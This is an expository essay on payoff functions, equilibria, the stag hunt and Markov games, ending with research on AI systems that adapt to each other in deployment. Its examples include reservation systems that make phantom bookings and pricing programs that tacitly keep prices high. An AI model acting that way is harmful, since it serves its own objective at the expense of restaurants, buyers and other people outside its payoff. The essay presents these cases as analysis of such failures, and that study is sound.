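# Payoff functions over joint actions: how one agent's success depends on what other agents do

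## From one agent's utility to a payoff that depends on every agent

In game theory, a payoff function assigns one agent a number for every combination of actions the agents could take. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program, and a higher number means the agent prefers the result. Because the number depends on the whole combination, an agent can't work out its payoff from its own action alone. For example, a driver's travel time depends on her route and on how many other drivers take it, and a shop's profit depends on its own prices and those of the shop across the street.

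The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the subject its present form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Most research on interacting agents has used their vocabulary of games ever since, as the textbook section *Multiagent Framework* notes, although the theory is meant for markets and road traffic as much as for chess. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also gave the standard account of what a utility number means for an agent deciding alone. This section starts with that account because payoff functions rely on it and share its limits.

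### A single agent choosing under uncertainty

The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a decision problem in which a person is deciding whether to live on a boat. Her two possible actions are moving aboard and staying in her home town. The two states of the world, which she can't control, are that the boat is seaworthy and that it isn't. An action and a state together produce an outcome, such as life on a storm-damaged boat.

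To get from there to a decision, the person needs a utility for each outcome (a number for how desirable she finds it) and a probability for each state. Say that life on a sound boat has utility 10, life as usual 6 and life on a damaged boat 0, and that the boat is seaworthy with probability 0.7. The expected utility of an action $a$ is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability:

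$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, u(o(a,s))$$

where $o(a,s)$ is the outcome of action $a$ in state $s$. Moving aboard has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Staying has 6, so she moves. If the probability of a sound boat were below 0.6, she would stay. Orthodox decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, and for one agent that is the whole rule.

The numbers 10, 6 and 0 need justification, since nobody observes a utility directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) derives them from preferences. If a person can compare any two of finitely many outcomes (completeness), and her preferences never form a cycle (transitivity), then some set of numbers ranks the outcomes as she does. Economists call such numbers ordinal. They represent only the ranking, so their averages are not meaningful. For example, a fifty-fifty gamble between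 outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, and one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But changing the top outcome's number from 5 to 10 keeps the same ranking of outcomes and raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

The remedy, which Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out, is to ask about gambles directly. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is 3/4. These utilities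 summarise which risks an agent would take. Whether they also measure pleasure or wellbeing is a separate question.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function exactly when its preferences over lotteries meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes in order of preference, some lottery between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same prize into two lotteries, at the same odds, never reverses the agent's preference between them.

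Both of the added conditions have critics. Against continuity, many people feel that no chance of winning $10 could justify any risk of death. (The usual reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note.) Independence faces a harder case, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Written out in utilities, the preference for the sure sum requires

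$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and the other preference requires the reverse inequality, so no assignment of utilities fits both. A table of payoffs would misdescribe how such a person responds to chance. Game theory in its standard form assumes the four conditions anyway, and the assumption matters most where agents randomise or can't predict each other.

### Zero, unit and the trouble with adding

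Putting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 was a free choice. Putting them at 1 and 5 would have forced Bangkok to 4, because 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. The new numbers come from the old ones by the rule $u' = 4u + 1$. In general, two von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when

$$u' = \alpha u + \beta, \quad \alpha > 0,$$

a relation that mathematicians call a positive affine transformation. It changes the zero and the unit, much as the step from Celsius to Fahrenheit does. Expected utilities change by the same rule, so the ranking of actions stays put.

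This determines which statements about utility are meaningful. "Cardiff is five times as good as Amsterdam" is true on the scale from 1 to 5 but makes no sense on the scale from 0 to 1. "The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff" is true on both. Harsanyi (2008) shows in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that comparisons of steps also have a meaning in behaviour, because an agent's gain from $X$ to $X'$ is larger than its gain from $Y$ to $Y'$ exactly when the agent prefers a coin toss between $X'$ and $Y$ to a coin toss between $Y'$ and $X$.

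Now suppose two people rank the holidays in the same order and both accept the lottery at a chance of 3/4, so each has utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1. One ticket to Cardiff and one to Bangkok are available. Their preferences don't determine whether the total utility depends on who gets which ticket. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Cardiff may be a dream come true for one of them and merely the best of a bad lot for the other. If we multiply one person's utilities by 100, the total is larger when that person goes to Cardiff, although neither person's choices change. *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) attributes the problem to the theory, because nothing in the von Neumann-Morgenstern account of personal preference depends on comparing people. That account alone is therefore not the place to discuss whether such comparisons are possible.

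Adding or averaging the utilities of different agents therefore requires a further assumption, which Harsanyi identifies as a common unit. The utilities don't need a common zero, since moving one person's zero adds the same constant to the total in every situation. A rule that considers only the worst-off person, such as the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, requires comparable levels but not comparable differences.

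Harsanyi thought both kinds of comparison meaningful. People make them all the time, such as when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He argued that if psychological laws explain why people's utility functions differ, then a judgement about someone else's utility can be right or wrong, so it is meaningful even if it is easy to get wrong. That seems a fair answer to critics such as Lionel Robbins, who denied that such comparisons had meaning. But Harsanyi also concedes that very little is known about those laws. His argument allows for an exchange rate between two people's utilities but doesn't provide one, so anyone who averages payoffs has to supply it.

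### A second agent enters

In the boat problem, the state of the hull doesn't depend on what anyone wants. *Multiagent Framework* treats nature as a special kind of agent that acts, perhaps at random, but has no preferences or strategy. If an agent with its own utility replaces nature, the columns of the decision table become that agent's actions, and every cell needs two utilities, one for each agent.

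The general notation is short. Number the agents from 1 to $n$, and let $A_i$ be the set of actions open to agent $i$. A joint action, or action profile, is a list $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ with one action for each agent. The joint action space is the set of all such lists:

$$A = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$$

Its size is the product of the sizes of the individual sets, so two agents with two actions each have 4 joint actions and ten such agents have 1,024. The payoff function of agent $i$ gives that agent a number for each joint action:

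$$u_i : A \to \mathbb{R}$$

Game theorists write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and split the joint action into $(a_i, a_{-i})$. This makes it easy to vary one agent's choice and hold the rest fixed. If agent $i$ switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ while nobody else moves, its payoff changes by $u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$. Even if the switch raises its payoff for one $a_{-i}$, it may well lower it for another.

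A payoff function combines two steps. An outcome function maps the joint action to an outcome, and the agent then values that outcome. The outcome function is the same for all agents, but each agent values outcomes in its own way. When the outcome also depends on chance, $u_i(a)$ is an expected utility, which is why the utilities have to be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities from the start.

A set of agents, their action sets and their payoff functions make up a normal-form game, also called a strategic-form game. All agents choose once, at the same moment. *Representations of Games*, a companion section of the same textbook, explains that an "action" can be a complete plan for every contingency, or even a whole control program for a robot, so the form can also represent games in which agents take turns. Its example is a sharing game over two identical items. Andy proposes to keep both, split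 them or give both away, and Barb hears the proposal and accepts or rejects it. Andy has three actions. Barb's plan must include an answer to each of the three proposals, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible plans. The joint action space therefore has 3 × 8 = 24 members, even though each player takes only one turn.

An agent can maximise its "own payoff" without being selfish, although the phrase suggests otherwise. *Representations of Games* defines an agent's utility to include everything the agent is interested in, including fairness, altruism and the good of society. If Barb would rather see both items lost than accept an unfair split, then rejection has the higher payoff for her, and she maximises her own payoff by rejecting. Somebody who fills in the cells with money or goods, and assumes that the agents care about nothing else, is assuming that they are selfish. This assumption is about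 those particular agents and can be false.

The definition also doesn't require any relation between different agents' payoff functions. At one extreme, all agents have the same payoff function (a common-payoff game). At the other, in zero-sum games, the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so one agent can only win what another loses. Most interactions lie in between. For example, two neighbouring shops both want a clean street but compete for the same customers.

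### Two cars, two routes

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies machines that act on behalf of people. It opens with a small example in which two autonomous cars each choose between route A, the autobahn, and route B, the beachfront. The passengers have their own payoffs, which may differ from the cars', but only the cars choose, so we consider only the cars' payoffs here.

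A car gets 6 for taking A and 2 for taking B, before any congestion. If both cars take A, each loses 3, which leaves 3. If both take B, each loses 2, which leaves 0. The four joint actions fit into a payoff matrix, where car 1 chooses the row and car 2 chooses the column. The first number in each cell is car 1's payoff.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
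| Car 1 takes B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Look at car 1's choice column by column. If car 2 takes A, car 1 gets 3 from A and 2 from B. If car 2 takes B, car 1 gets 6 from A and 0 from B. A best response is an action that gives an agent its highest payoff against given actions of the others, in symbols an $a_i$ with

$$u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } a_i' \in A_i.$$

Route A is car 1's best response whether car 2 takes A or B. An action that is a best response whatever the other agents do is called dominant. It is strictly dominant if it does better than every alternative in every case, as A does here. The game is symmetric, so A is also dominant for car 2.

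Agents can also randomise by playing a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their actions. The payoff of a mixed strategy is its expected payoff. Suppose car 2 takes A with probability $q$. Then car 1 expects $3q + 6(1-q) = 6 - 3q$ from route A and $2q$ from route B. The difference is $6 - 5q$, which is always at least 1, so route A is better for car 1 however car 2 randomises. Car 1 therefore lowers its expected payoff if it puts any positive probability on B.

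A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a joint action, possibly randomised, in which every agent plays a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own action. Both cars taking A is an equilibrium because a car that switches to B drops from 3 to 2. It is the only equilibrium. When the cars take different routes, the car on B can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by moving to A, and when both are on B, either can raise its payoff from 0 to 6 by moving to A alone.

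This game is unusually easy to solve because it has dominant actions, which rock-paper-scissors lacks. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0 in rock-paper-scissors, at least one player could do better by switching from any pair of fixed moves, so no such pair is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, both players use a mixed strategy, choosing each move with probability 1/3. Every reply to this strategy has an expected payoff of 0, so neither player can gain by deviating.

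In the road example, equilibrium alone doesn't establish whether the result is good for the cars as a group. Judging that requires a measure of welfare, which combines the agents' payoffs into a single number. Sourbut and colleagues use the average. (The sum would rank the joint actions the same way, since the number of agents is fixed.) The average is 3 when both cars take A, 4 when they take different routes and 0 when both take B. Each car does best by taking A whatever the other does, so they average 3 when they could have averaged 4. Sourbut and colleagues call 4 the maximal welfare and distinguish it from the ideal welfare of 6, which would require each car to have the autobahn to itself.

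It is unclear how much worse an average of 3 is than an average of 4, because the average depends on the unit of each car's payoff. Multiplying all of car 2's payoffs by 10 changes none of its preferences, so both cars still take A, but the average there becomes 16.5. With car 1 on A and car 2 on B, the average is (6 + 20)/2 = 13, so separating the cars this way is now worse on average than congestion. With the routes swapped, the average is (2 + 60)/2 = 31. Adding 10 to all of car 2's original payoffs instead raises every average by 5 and leaves their order unchanged, as Harsanyi's point about zeros implies. Comparing 4 with 3 is meaningful only if a unit of payoff counts the same for both cars, which is a natural assumption when identical cars score speed and comfort identically.

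One part of the complaint holds whatever units each car's payoffs are measured in. Neither separated outcome gives both cars more than 3, since the car on the beachfront gets 2. But if the cars toss a shared coin to decide who gets the autobahn, each expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4. Both prefer the coin toss to the equilibrium, and they still would if either car's payoffs were ten times as large. They need a shared coin to reach 4. If each car randomises separately, taking A with the same probability $p$, its expected payoff is $8p - 5p^2$, which peaks at only 3.2, when $p$ is 0.8. Even with a shared coin, the cars need some way to enforce the result, because the loser can still gain 1 by driving onto the autobahn anyway.

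The result also depends on whether each car's payoff includes the other car's outcome. Suppose each car's payoff is its own entry in the matrix plus half of the other car's entry. If both take the autobahn, each now gets 4.5. If they separate, the car on the autobahn gets 7 and the car on the beachfront gets 5. If both take the beachfront, each still gets 0. The beachfront is now the better reply to a car on the autobahn, 5 against 4.5. (Any weight above one third on the other car's entry has this effect.) The autobahn is still the better reply to a car on the beachfront, 7 against 0. There are now two equilibria without randomising, and in both the cars take different routes. But neither car has a dominant action any more, so neither can work out its best route using only its own payoff function.

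## Why an agent can no longer simply maximise

An agent can follow the instruction "take the action with the highest payoff" if it has a dominant action. Each of the two cars had one until its payoff included half of the other car's, which left the instruction incomplete. To maximise $u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ over its own action, agent $i$ needs a value for $a_{-i}$, which the other agents choose. Without that value, it can only list its best response to each combination of actions the others might take.

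In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern compared an economy of one person with an economy of many. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, has certain wants and goods, and looks for the use of the goods that satisfies him most. This is an ordinary maximum problem, even if it is hard and has hundreds of variables. Where Crusoe can't control a variable, such as the weather, he can describe it statistically and maximise an expected value. A participant in an economy with other people also wants the best result, but that result depends on what the others do, and they want the best results for themselves. Each participant is trying to maximise a function without controlling all of its variables. Von Neumann and Morgenstern concluded that this is a mixture of several conflicting maximum problems and not itself a maximum problem.

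Von Neumann and Morgenstern didn't expect statistics to help, because the other participants reason too. A theory of rational behaviour for one participant has to cover the others as well, and each can take into account what the theory prescribes for the rest. They also rejected "the greatest good for the greatest number" as a solution, since it requires maximising two functions at once, and usually no single choice maximises both.

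### Four rules for one stag hunt

An agent has to choose its action without knowing $a_{-i}$, the actions of the others. The main ways to do this are to form a belief about what the others will do, assume the worst case, play its part in an equilibrium, or choose jointly with the others as a team. These approaches are easiest to compare on a single game, the stag hunt, which goes back to a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. They can catch the stag only together, and it is worth 4 to each. A hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

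| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunter 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunter 1's best choice depends on what he believes hunter 2 will do. Suppose he thinks hunter 2 will hunt stag with probability $p$. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of $4p$, while hunting hare always yields 3, so hunter 1 should hunt stag if $p$ is above 0.75. If he has no idea what hunter 2 will do and so sets $p$ to 0.5, hunting stag has an expected payoff of only 2, and he should hunt hare.

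This turns the game back into the boat problem, with hunter 2 in place of the hull. But the hull's condition doesn't depend on what the buyer expects, whereas hunter 2's choice depends on what she expects hunter 1 to do. To justify a $p$ of 0.9, hunter 1 needs a view of hunter 2's estimate of what he will do, which depends on her view of his estimate, and so on. Assuming that both hunters are rational, and that both know it, doesn't end the regress. Each hunter's best choice is to match what they expect the other to choose, so the assumption allows every $p$ from 0 to 1.

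The usual answer is that a hunter has to act on some odds anyway, and can estimate them from experience. If hunter 2 went for the stag on 18 of the last 20 mornings, then 0.9 is a reasonable estimate. It can be rough, because the hunter only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 0.75. I think this defence works only if hunter 2 is still choosing the way she did on those mornings.

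**The worst case.** A hunter who distrusts all such estimates can use the maximin rule, which picks the action whose lowest possible payoff is highest:

$$\max_{a_i} \min_{a_{-i}} u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$$

The lowest payoff is 0 for stag and 3 for hare, so hare is the maximin choice. Randomising doesn't change this, because a hunter who goes for the stag with probability $x$ expects only $3(1-x)$ if the other hunts hare, and that is highest when $x$ is 0.

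Maximin takes no account of how likely the worst case is. If the stag were worth 4,000 to each hunter, and hunter 2 had turned up for it every morning for ten years, hunter 1 would still choose the hare under this rule. Maximin makes more sense when the agents' interests are opposed, because the other side is then trying to bring about the worst case. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players use maximin strategies (randomising if necessary), the result is a Nash equilibrium. *Reevaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which applies game theory to ranking AI models, notes that approximating an equilibrium of such a game is also computationally tractable, and that the equilibria are interchangeable, so a player can play its part in any of them without knowing which one the other player has in mind.

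The stag hunt doesn't have the last property. If one hunter plays her part in "both hunt stag" and the other plays his part in "both hunt hare", she gets nothing. A milder version of maximin is still useful here. If hunter 1 is sure only that hunter 2 hunts stag at least 80% of the time, her worst-case expected payoff from hunting stag is 3.2, which is higher than her payoff from hunting hare.

Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is another, because a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. In a third, randomised equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 0.75. *Stag Hunt*, a tutorial with the same payoffs, gives the general formula for this probability as the value of the hare divided by the value of the shared stag. In this equilibrium, each hunter does no better on average than by hunting hare, with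 an expected payoff of 3, and 37.5% of the time exactly one of them hunts stag and gets nothing.

So equilibrium rules out the two mismatched joint actions among the unrandomised ones, but a hunter still can't use it to decide what to do. A 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP makes a similar complaint about game theory, that the advice to "play an equilibrium" has limited predictive power when there are several. It also complains that equilibria are hard to compute, that it's hard to see how players would reach one, and that the theory leaves out the salient options people tend to settle on. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* illustrates the point about salience. Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Both get 1 from up-left and from down-right, and both get 0 otherwise. The two good outcomes have identical payoffs,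 so no rule based only on payoffs can choose between them.

Game theorists have proposed further criteria for selecting an equilibrium. Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that is better for everyone, which here is the stag. Risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed in 1988, favours the hare in this game, because a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action expects 3 from the hare and 2 from the stag. If the hare were worth less than 2, both criteria would favour the stag. With a hare worth 3 they conflict, so knowing both does little to help a hunter choose. Risk dominance has some support as a forecast of what populations do, since according to the tutorial the risk-dominant equilibrium tends to prevail in evolutionary models with random disturbances.

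Equilibrium is also a useful test of agreements. If the hunters can talk beforehand and agree to hunt the stag, neither has a reason to break the agreement. Equilibrium also requires less knowledge than its critics sometimes suppose. As Cleo Nardo points out in *Game Theory without Argmax* (2023), players are in equilibrium whenever each one's choice is best given the others' choices, however those choices came about, for example through reasoning, natural selection or the training of a neural network. That seems right, but we still need to know whether the process reaches an equilibrium, and which one.

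**Choosing as a team.** The hunters can also ask, "What should we do?" A team controls every variable in the joint action, so it faces a maximum problem like Crusoe's. It compares all four cells, finds that a payoff of 4 each is best for both hunters, and assigns them both to hunt the stag. Each hunter then does her part. The team doesn't need an exchange rate between their utilities, because both prefer the same cell.

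Each hunter controls only her own action. If hunter 1 reasons as a team member and hunter 2 doesn't, hunter 1 may well get 0, so a cautious team member will want to know how likely it is that the other hunter is one too. The threshold probability is again 0.75. And when interests diverge, a member can gain by not doing her part, like the car that was supposed to take the beachfront. The team answer is safest if it is a strong Nash equilibrium, a strict test used in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*. A joint action passes if no group of agents, including the group of all of them, could gain by changing its actions together. Both hunting stag passes, but both hunting hare fails because the pair could gain by switching to stag together.

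The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. In this game, two players each cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, but it isn't strong, because both players would gain by switching together to cooperation. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, because each player would then gain by defecting. A strong equilibrium can exist if the players choose programs instead of actions. In the same post, each player submits a program that plays on its behalf and can reason about the other program, and some pairs of programs cooperate in a strong equilibrium. Teams worried about disloyal members can usually rely on something else too, such as an enforceable agreement, a common owner or programs that can inspect each other. Where they have nothing of the kind, I think the worry stands.

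### Choice rules other than maximisation

All of this assumes that each agent takes the best option once it knows what the others do. Nardo drops that assumption too. In the standard theory, the operation "argmax" takes a payoff for each option and returns the options with the highest payoff. Nardo replaces it with an arbitrary choice rule $\psi_i$, which takes the same input and returns whichever options agent $i$ finds acceptable. Some agents accept any option at least as good as a fixed default (satisficers). Others accept anything in, say, the top tenth of their options (a version of what researchers call quantilisers). A joint action is then an equilibrium if every agent's action is acceptable to that agent, given the actions of the others:

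$$a_i \in \psi_i\big(u_i(\cdot, a_{-i})\big) \quad \text{for every } i$$

where the dot marks the place of the agent's own action. If every $\psi_i$ is argmax, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium without randomising.

In the two-car example with the original payoffs, car 1 maximises, so it takes the autobahn. Car 2 is a satisficer whose default is the beachfront, so it accepts either the beachfront or the autobahn, which is always better. There are now two equilibria. In one, both cars take the autobahn and get 3 each. In the other, car 2 takes the beachfront, so car 1 gets 6 and car 2 gets 2, an average of 4. Having one satisficer makes the higher average possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the stag hunt, a satisficer whose default is the hare leaves the same two joint actions as equilibria.

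The generalisation also gives a formal version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark. A group of choice rules combines into a single choice rule, which takes a game and returns its equilibria, but combining maximisers this way doesn't produce a maximiser. In Nardo's prisoner's dilemma, two maximisers end up with 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. The group's choice may not even depend only on outcomes. Nardo imagines two children, Angelica and Tommy, with a cookie each. If only Angelica is awake, she steals Tommy's cookie, and if only Tommy is awake, he gets them both into trouble. If both are awake or both are asleep, each keeps one cookie. Yet only both being awake is an equilibrium, because if both are asleep, Angelica could do better by waking up and stealing. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors without randomising, have no equilibrium, so the group has nothing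 to choose.

One reader commented that the construction seemed "pretty trivial". Nardo agreed that it is mathematically trivial, but replied that it is useful because it lets definitions for many agents reduce to definitions for one. The new rules also may not describe any new behaviour. For a single game, we could always give the satisficer car a payoff of 1 for acceptable routes and 0 for the others, and call it a maximiser. But we'd have to rewrite those payoffs for every new game, while the rule "anything at least as good as the beachfront" stays the same. A fixed rule is more convenient, but it doesn't help with choosing between equilibria, and as the cars show, looser rules can add equilibria.

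Nardo also sketches a speculative extension in which a change in one agent's action is evidence about the others' actions. If the two hunters are perfect copies of each other, the mismatched cells are ruled out. Each then compares 4 for stag with 3 for hare, and hunts stag. Decision theorists have long disputed whether a hunter should reason like this, given that her choice doesn't cause the other's, and the payoff function alone doesn't settle the question.

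### Payoffs that arrive over time

The hunters choose once. Most agents act repeatedly, and what they do today affects what they can do tomorrow. For a single agent, the standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ tells the agent what to do in each state, possibly at random. Write $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the state and the action at step $t$. The agent looks for the policy that gives the highest expected value of the discounted sum

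$$R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots$$

A reward function can also reward intermediate progress, but that doesn't affect the argument, which depends on $P$ and $R$ staying the same whatever policy the agent adopts.

A Markov game has several agents in the same process. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953 as stochastic games, and Michael Littman proposed them in 1994 as a framework for machines that learn among other learners. The next state, drawn from $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and each agent's reward, $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, now depend on the joint action. Agent $i$'s expected sum of rewards therefore depends on everyone's policy, so in general no policy is best for it regardless of what the others do.

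If the other agents' policies stay fixed, however, agent $i$ is back in an MDP. Write $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ for the probability that the others take the actions $a_{-i}$ in state $s$. If they randomise independently, this is the product of their separate probabilities. Averaging the transitions and the rewards over what the others do gives

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

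$$R_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The new transition probabilities still add up to 1 and depend only on the current state and agent $i$'s action, which is all an MDP requires. The other agents are now part of the environment, so any method that solves MDPs will find a best response to them for agent $i$.

For example, suppose the hunters return to the same forest every season, and hunting stag can ruin it. The probability of ruin after each season is 0.2 if both hunt stag, 0.1 if one does and 0 if neither does. A ruined forest yields nothing from then on. Hunter 2 hunts stag with probability 0.8. For hunter 1, stag then has an average reward of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and a ruin probability of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18. Hare has a reward of 3 and a ruin probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. With a discount factor of 0.9, always hunting stag is worth 3.2 /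 (1 − 0.9 × 0.82), or about 12.2. Always hunting hare is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.92), or about 17.4. Hunter 1 should therefore hunt hare, although stag has the higher average reward in any one season.

Both averages contain $\pi_{-i}$, so the solution is only good for the partner it was computed from. Suppose an agent and a partner each choose left or right in every round, and the agent gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. While the agent chooses at random, the partner goes left 90% of the time. Left has an average reward of 0.9 and right has 0.1, so the agent learns to always go left. Then the partner changes and goes left only 20% of the time. The agent's policy now averages 0.2, while always going right would average 0.8. The rules and the agent's reward function haven't changed, and the learned policy still scores 0.9 if we test it on more rounds recorded before the partner changed.

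### When the partner changes because of the agent

In that example, the partner could have changed for reasons of its own. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) consider partners who change in response to the agent. They call this endogenous non-stationarity. When a policy is put to use, other people, institutions and programs adapt to it, which changes the transitions or rewards the policy then faces. The train-test-deploy gap is their term for the difference between a policy's performance on historical data and its performance in use. They call the usual way of building AI systems "solipsistic" because it trains and tests a system against a world that doesn't respond.

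In one example, set on a Friday evening in 2027, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing programs respond to the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though each system does well by its own objective.

The central formal claim is that optimisation can undermine itself. It does so for a policy if the change that most improves the policy's performance in training makes its performance in use worse. The matching game can illustrate this if the agent's partner prefers not to match and adapts gradually. Suppose that when the agent goes left with probability $x$, for $x$ from 0.5 to 1, the partner settles on going left with probability $1.4 - x$. At $x = 0.5$, the partner's probability is 0.9, as in the historical record.

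| Agent goes left | Partner goes left, after adapting | Agent's payoff on the old record | Agent's payoff in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

On the old record, going left more often always gives a higher payoff. In use, the payoff peaks at $x = 0.7$ and then falls, and the fully trained policy does worse than tossing a coin. Going left more often directly helps the agent as long as the partner still goes left more than half the time, but it indirectly hurts the agent through the partner's response. Past 0.7, the indirect effect is larger.

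Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens under four conditions: the other agents best-respond to the agent's policy, their responses change smoothly with that policy, the agent's change would have raised its payoff if the others had not adapted, and their adaptation harms the agent. If the responses are also strong enough, a change that raises the agent's payoff in training lowers it in use.

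The result depends heavily on the fourth condition. If the agent's partner wants to match, her adaptation helps the agent. If she settles on going left with probability $0.8 + 0.2x$, the policy of always going left earns 1 in use, more than the 0.9 it earned on the record. The same doubt applies to one of the paper's own examples, pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without any agreement between them. Their mutual adaptation benefits the sellers at the buyers' expense. This is a good example of harm to people outside the programs' payoff functions, but not of a policy that undermines itself. The proof establishes that the problem can arise, which is less than the paper's title claims. We can use the conditions to decide where to look for the problem, but how often they hold is an empirical question.

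Even if adaptation stops short of that, it can move a group from one equilibrium to another. The stag hunt shows how this could happen. Suppose a large population of hunters meets in random pairs, and everyone hunts stag. Now add programs that always hunt hare. Hunting stag gives the remaining hunters a higher payoff than hunting hare only while the programs make up less than a quarter of the population. Above that share, the others do better by switching to hare, and each ends up with a payoff of 3 instead of the original 4. Removing the programs afterwards doesn't restore stag hunting, since no hunter gains by being the first to switch back. Trivedi and colleagues use the term "equilibrium selection risk" for the loss of welfare in such a shift. They point out that a finite Markov game always has an equilibrium in which no agent can gain by changing its policy from any state, and typically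 has several.

This problem disappears if the other agents' policies are fixed, because the averaged MDP is then exact and the agent can correctly treat the others as part of the environment. If their policies change for reasons unrelated to the agent, it has an ordinary problem of outdated data and can learn again from newer data. A single driver among ten thousand can also ignore her own effect on the others, at least until thousands of cars run the same program. Trivedi and colleagues themselves expect solipsistic methods to stay effective in narrow domains, and they say that a weak system may provoke only small adaptations.

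A more ambitious version of the reply covers agents that do react. If a partner reacts by a fixed rule, we can include whatever she reacts to in the state. Suppose the partner in the matching game always copies the agent's previous action. If we treat that action as the state, the agent is in an MDP again, and it can match in every round from the second onwards by never changing its action. On this view, adaptation only makes the prediction problem larger, and a capable enough system could solve it.

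Trivedi and colleagues object that a new system creates situations for which no records exist, that people who know about a prediction may respond to it, and that there are too many possible joint behaviours to model. If the partner also models the agent, each model has to include the other, and stopping at some depth means treating part of the partner as fixed again. I find the objection persuasive for partners who keep revising their rules, but much less so for partners whose rules are stable and visible, like the copier.

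Sometimes the agent doesn't need to predict its partner. In the matching game, the maximin policy is to go left half the time, which earns 0.5 against every possible partner, so its score is the same in training and in use. But it gives up the 0.58 that was available against the slowly adapting partner and the 1 available against the one who wanted to match. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test systems against partners who adapt, which would have shown that the 0.9 on the old record was misleading. But the score would then depend on which partner the developers chose, since always going left earns 0.4 against the slowly adapting partner and 1 against the one who wanted to match.

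## All-or-nothing success: how joint actions produce it

In the stag hunt, the outcome function specifies that catching a stag takes two hunters. Separately, both hunters value a share of a stag more than a hare. A payoff table merges these two facts into one number per cell. Separating them lets us change one while holding the other fixed.

With $g$ for the outcome function and $v_i$ for agent $i$'s valuation of outcomes, the payoff is

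$$u_i(a) = v_i(g(a))$$

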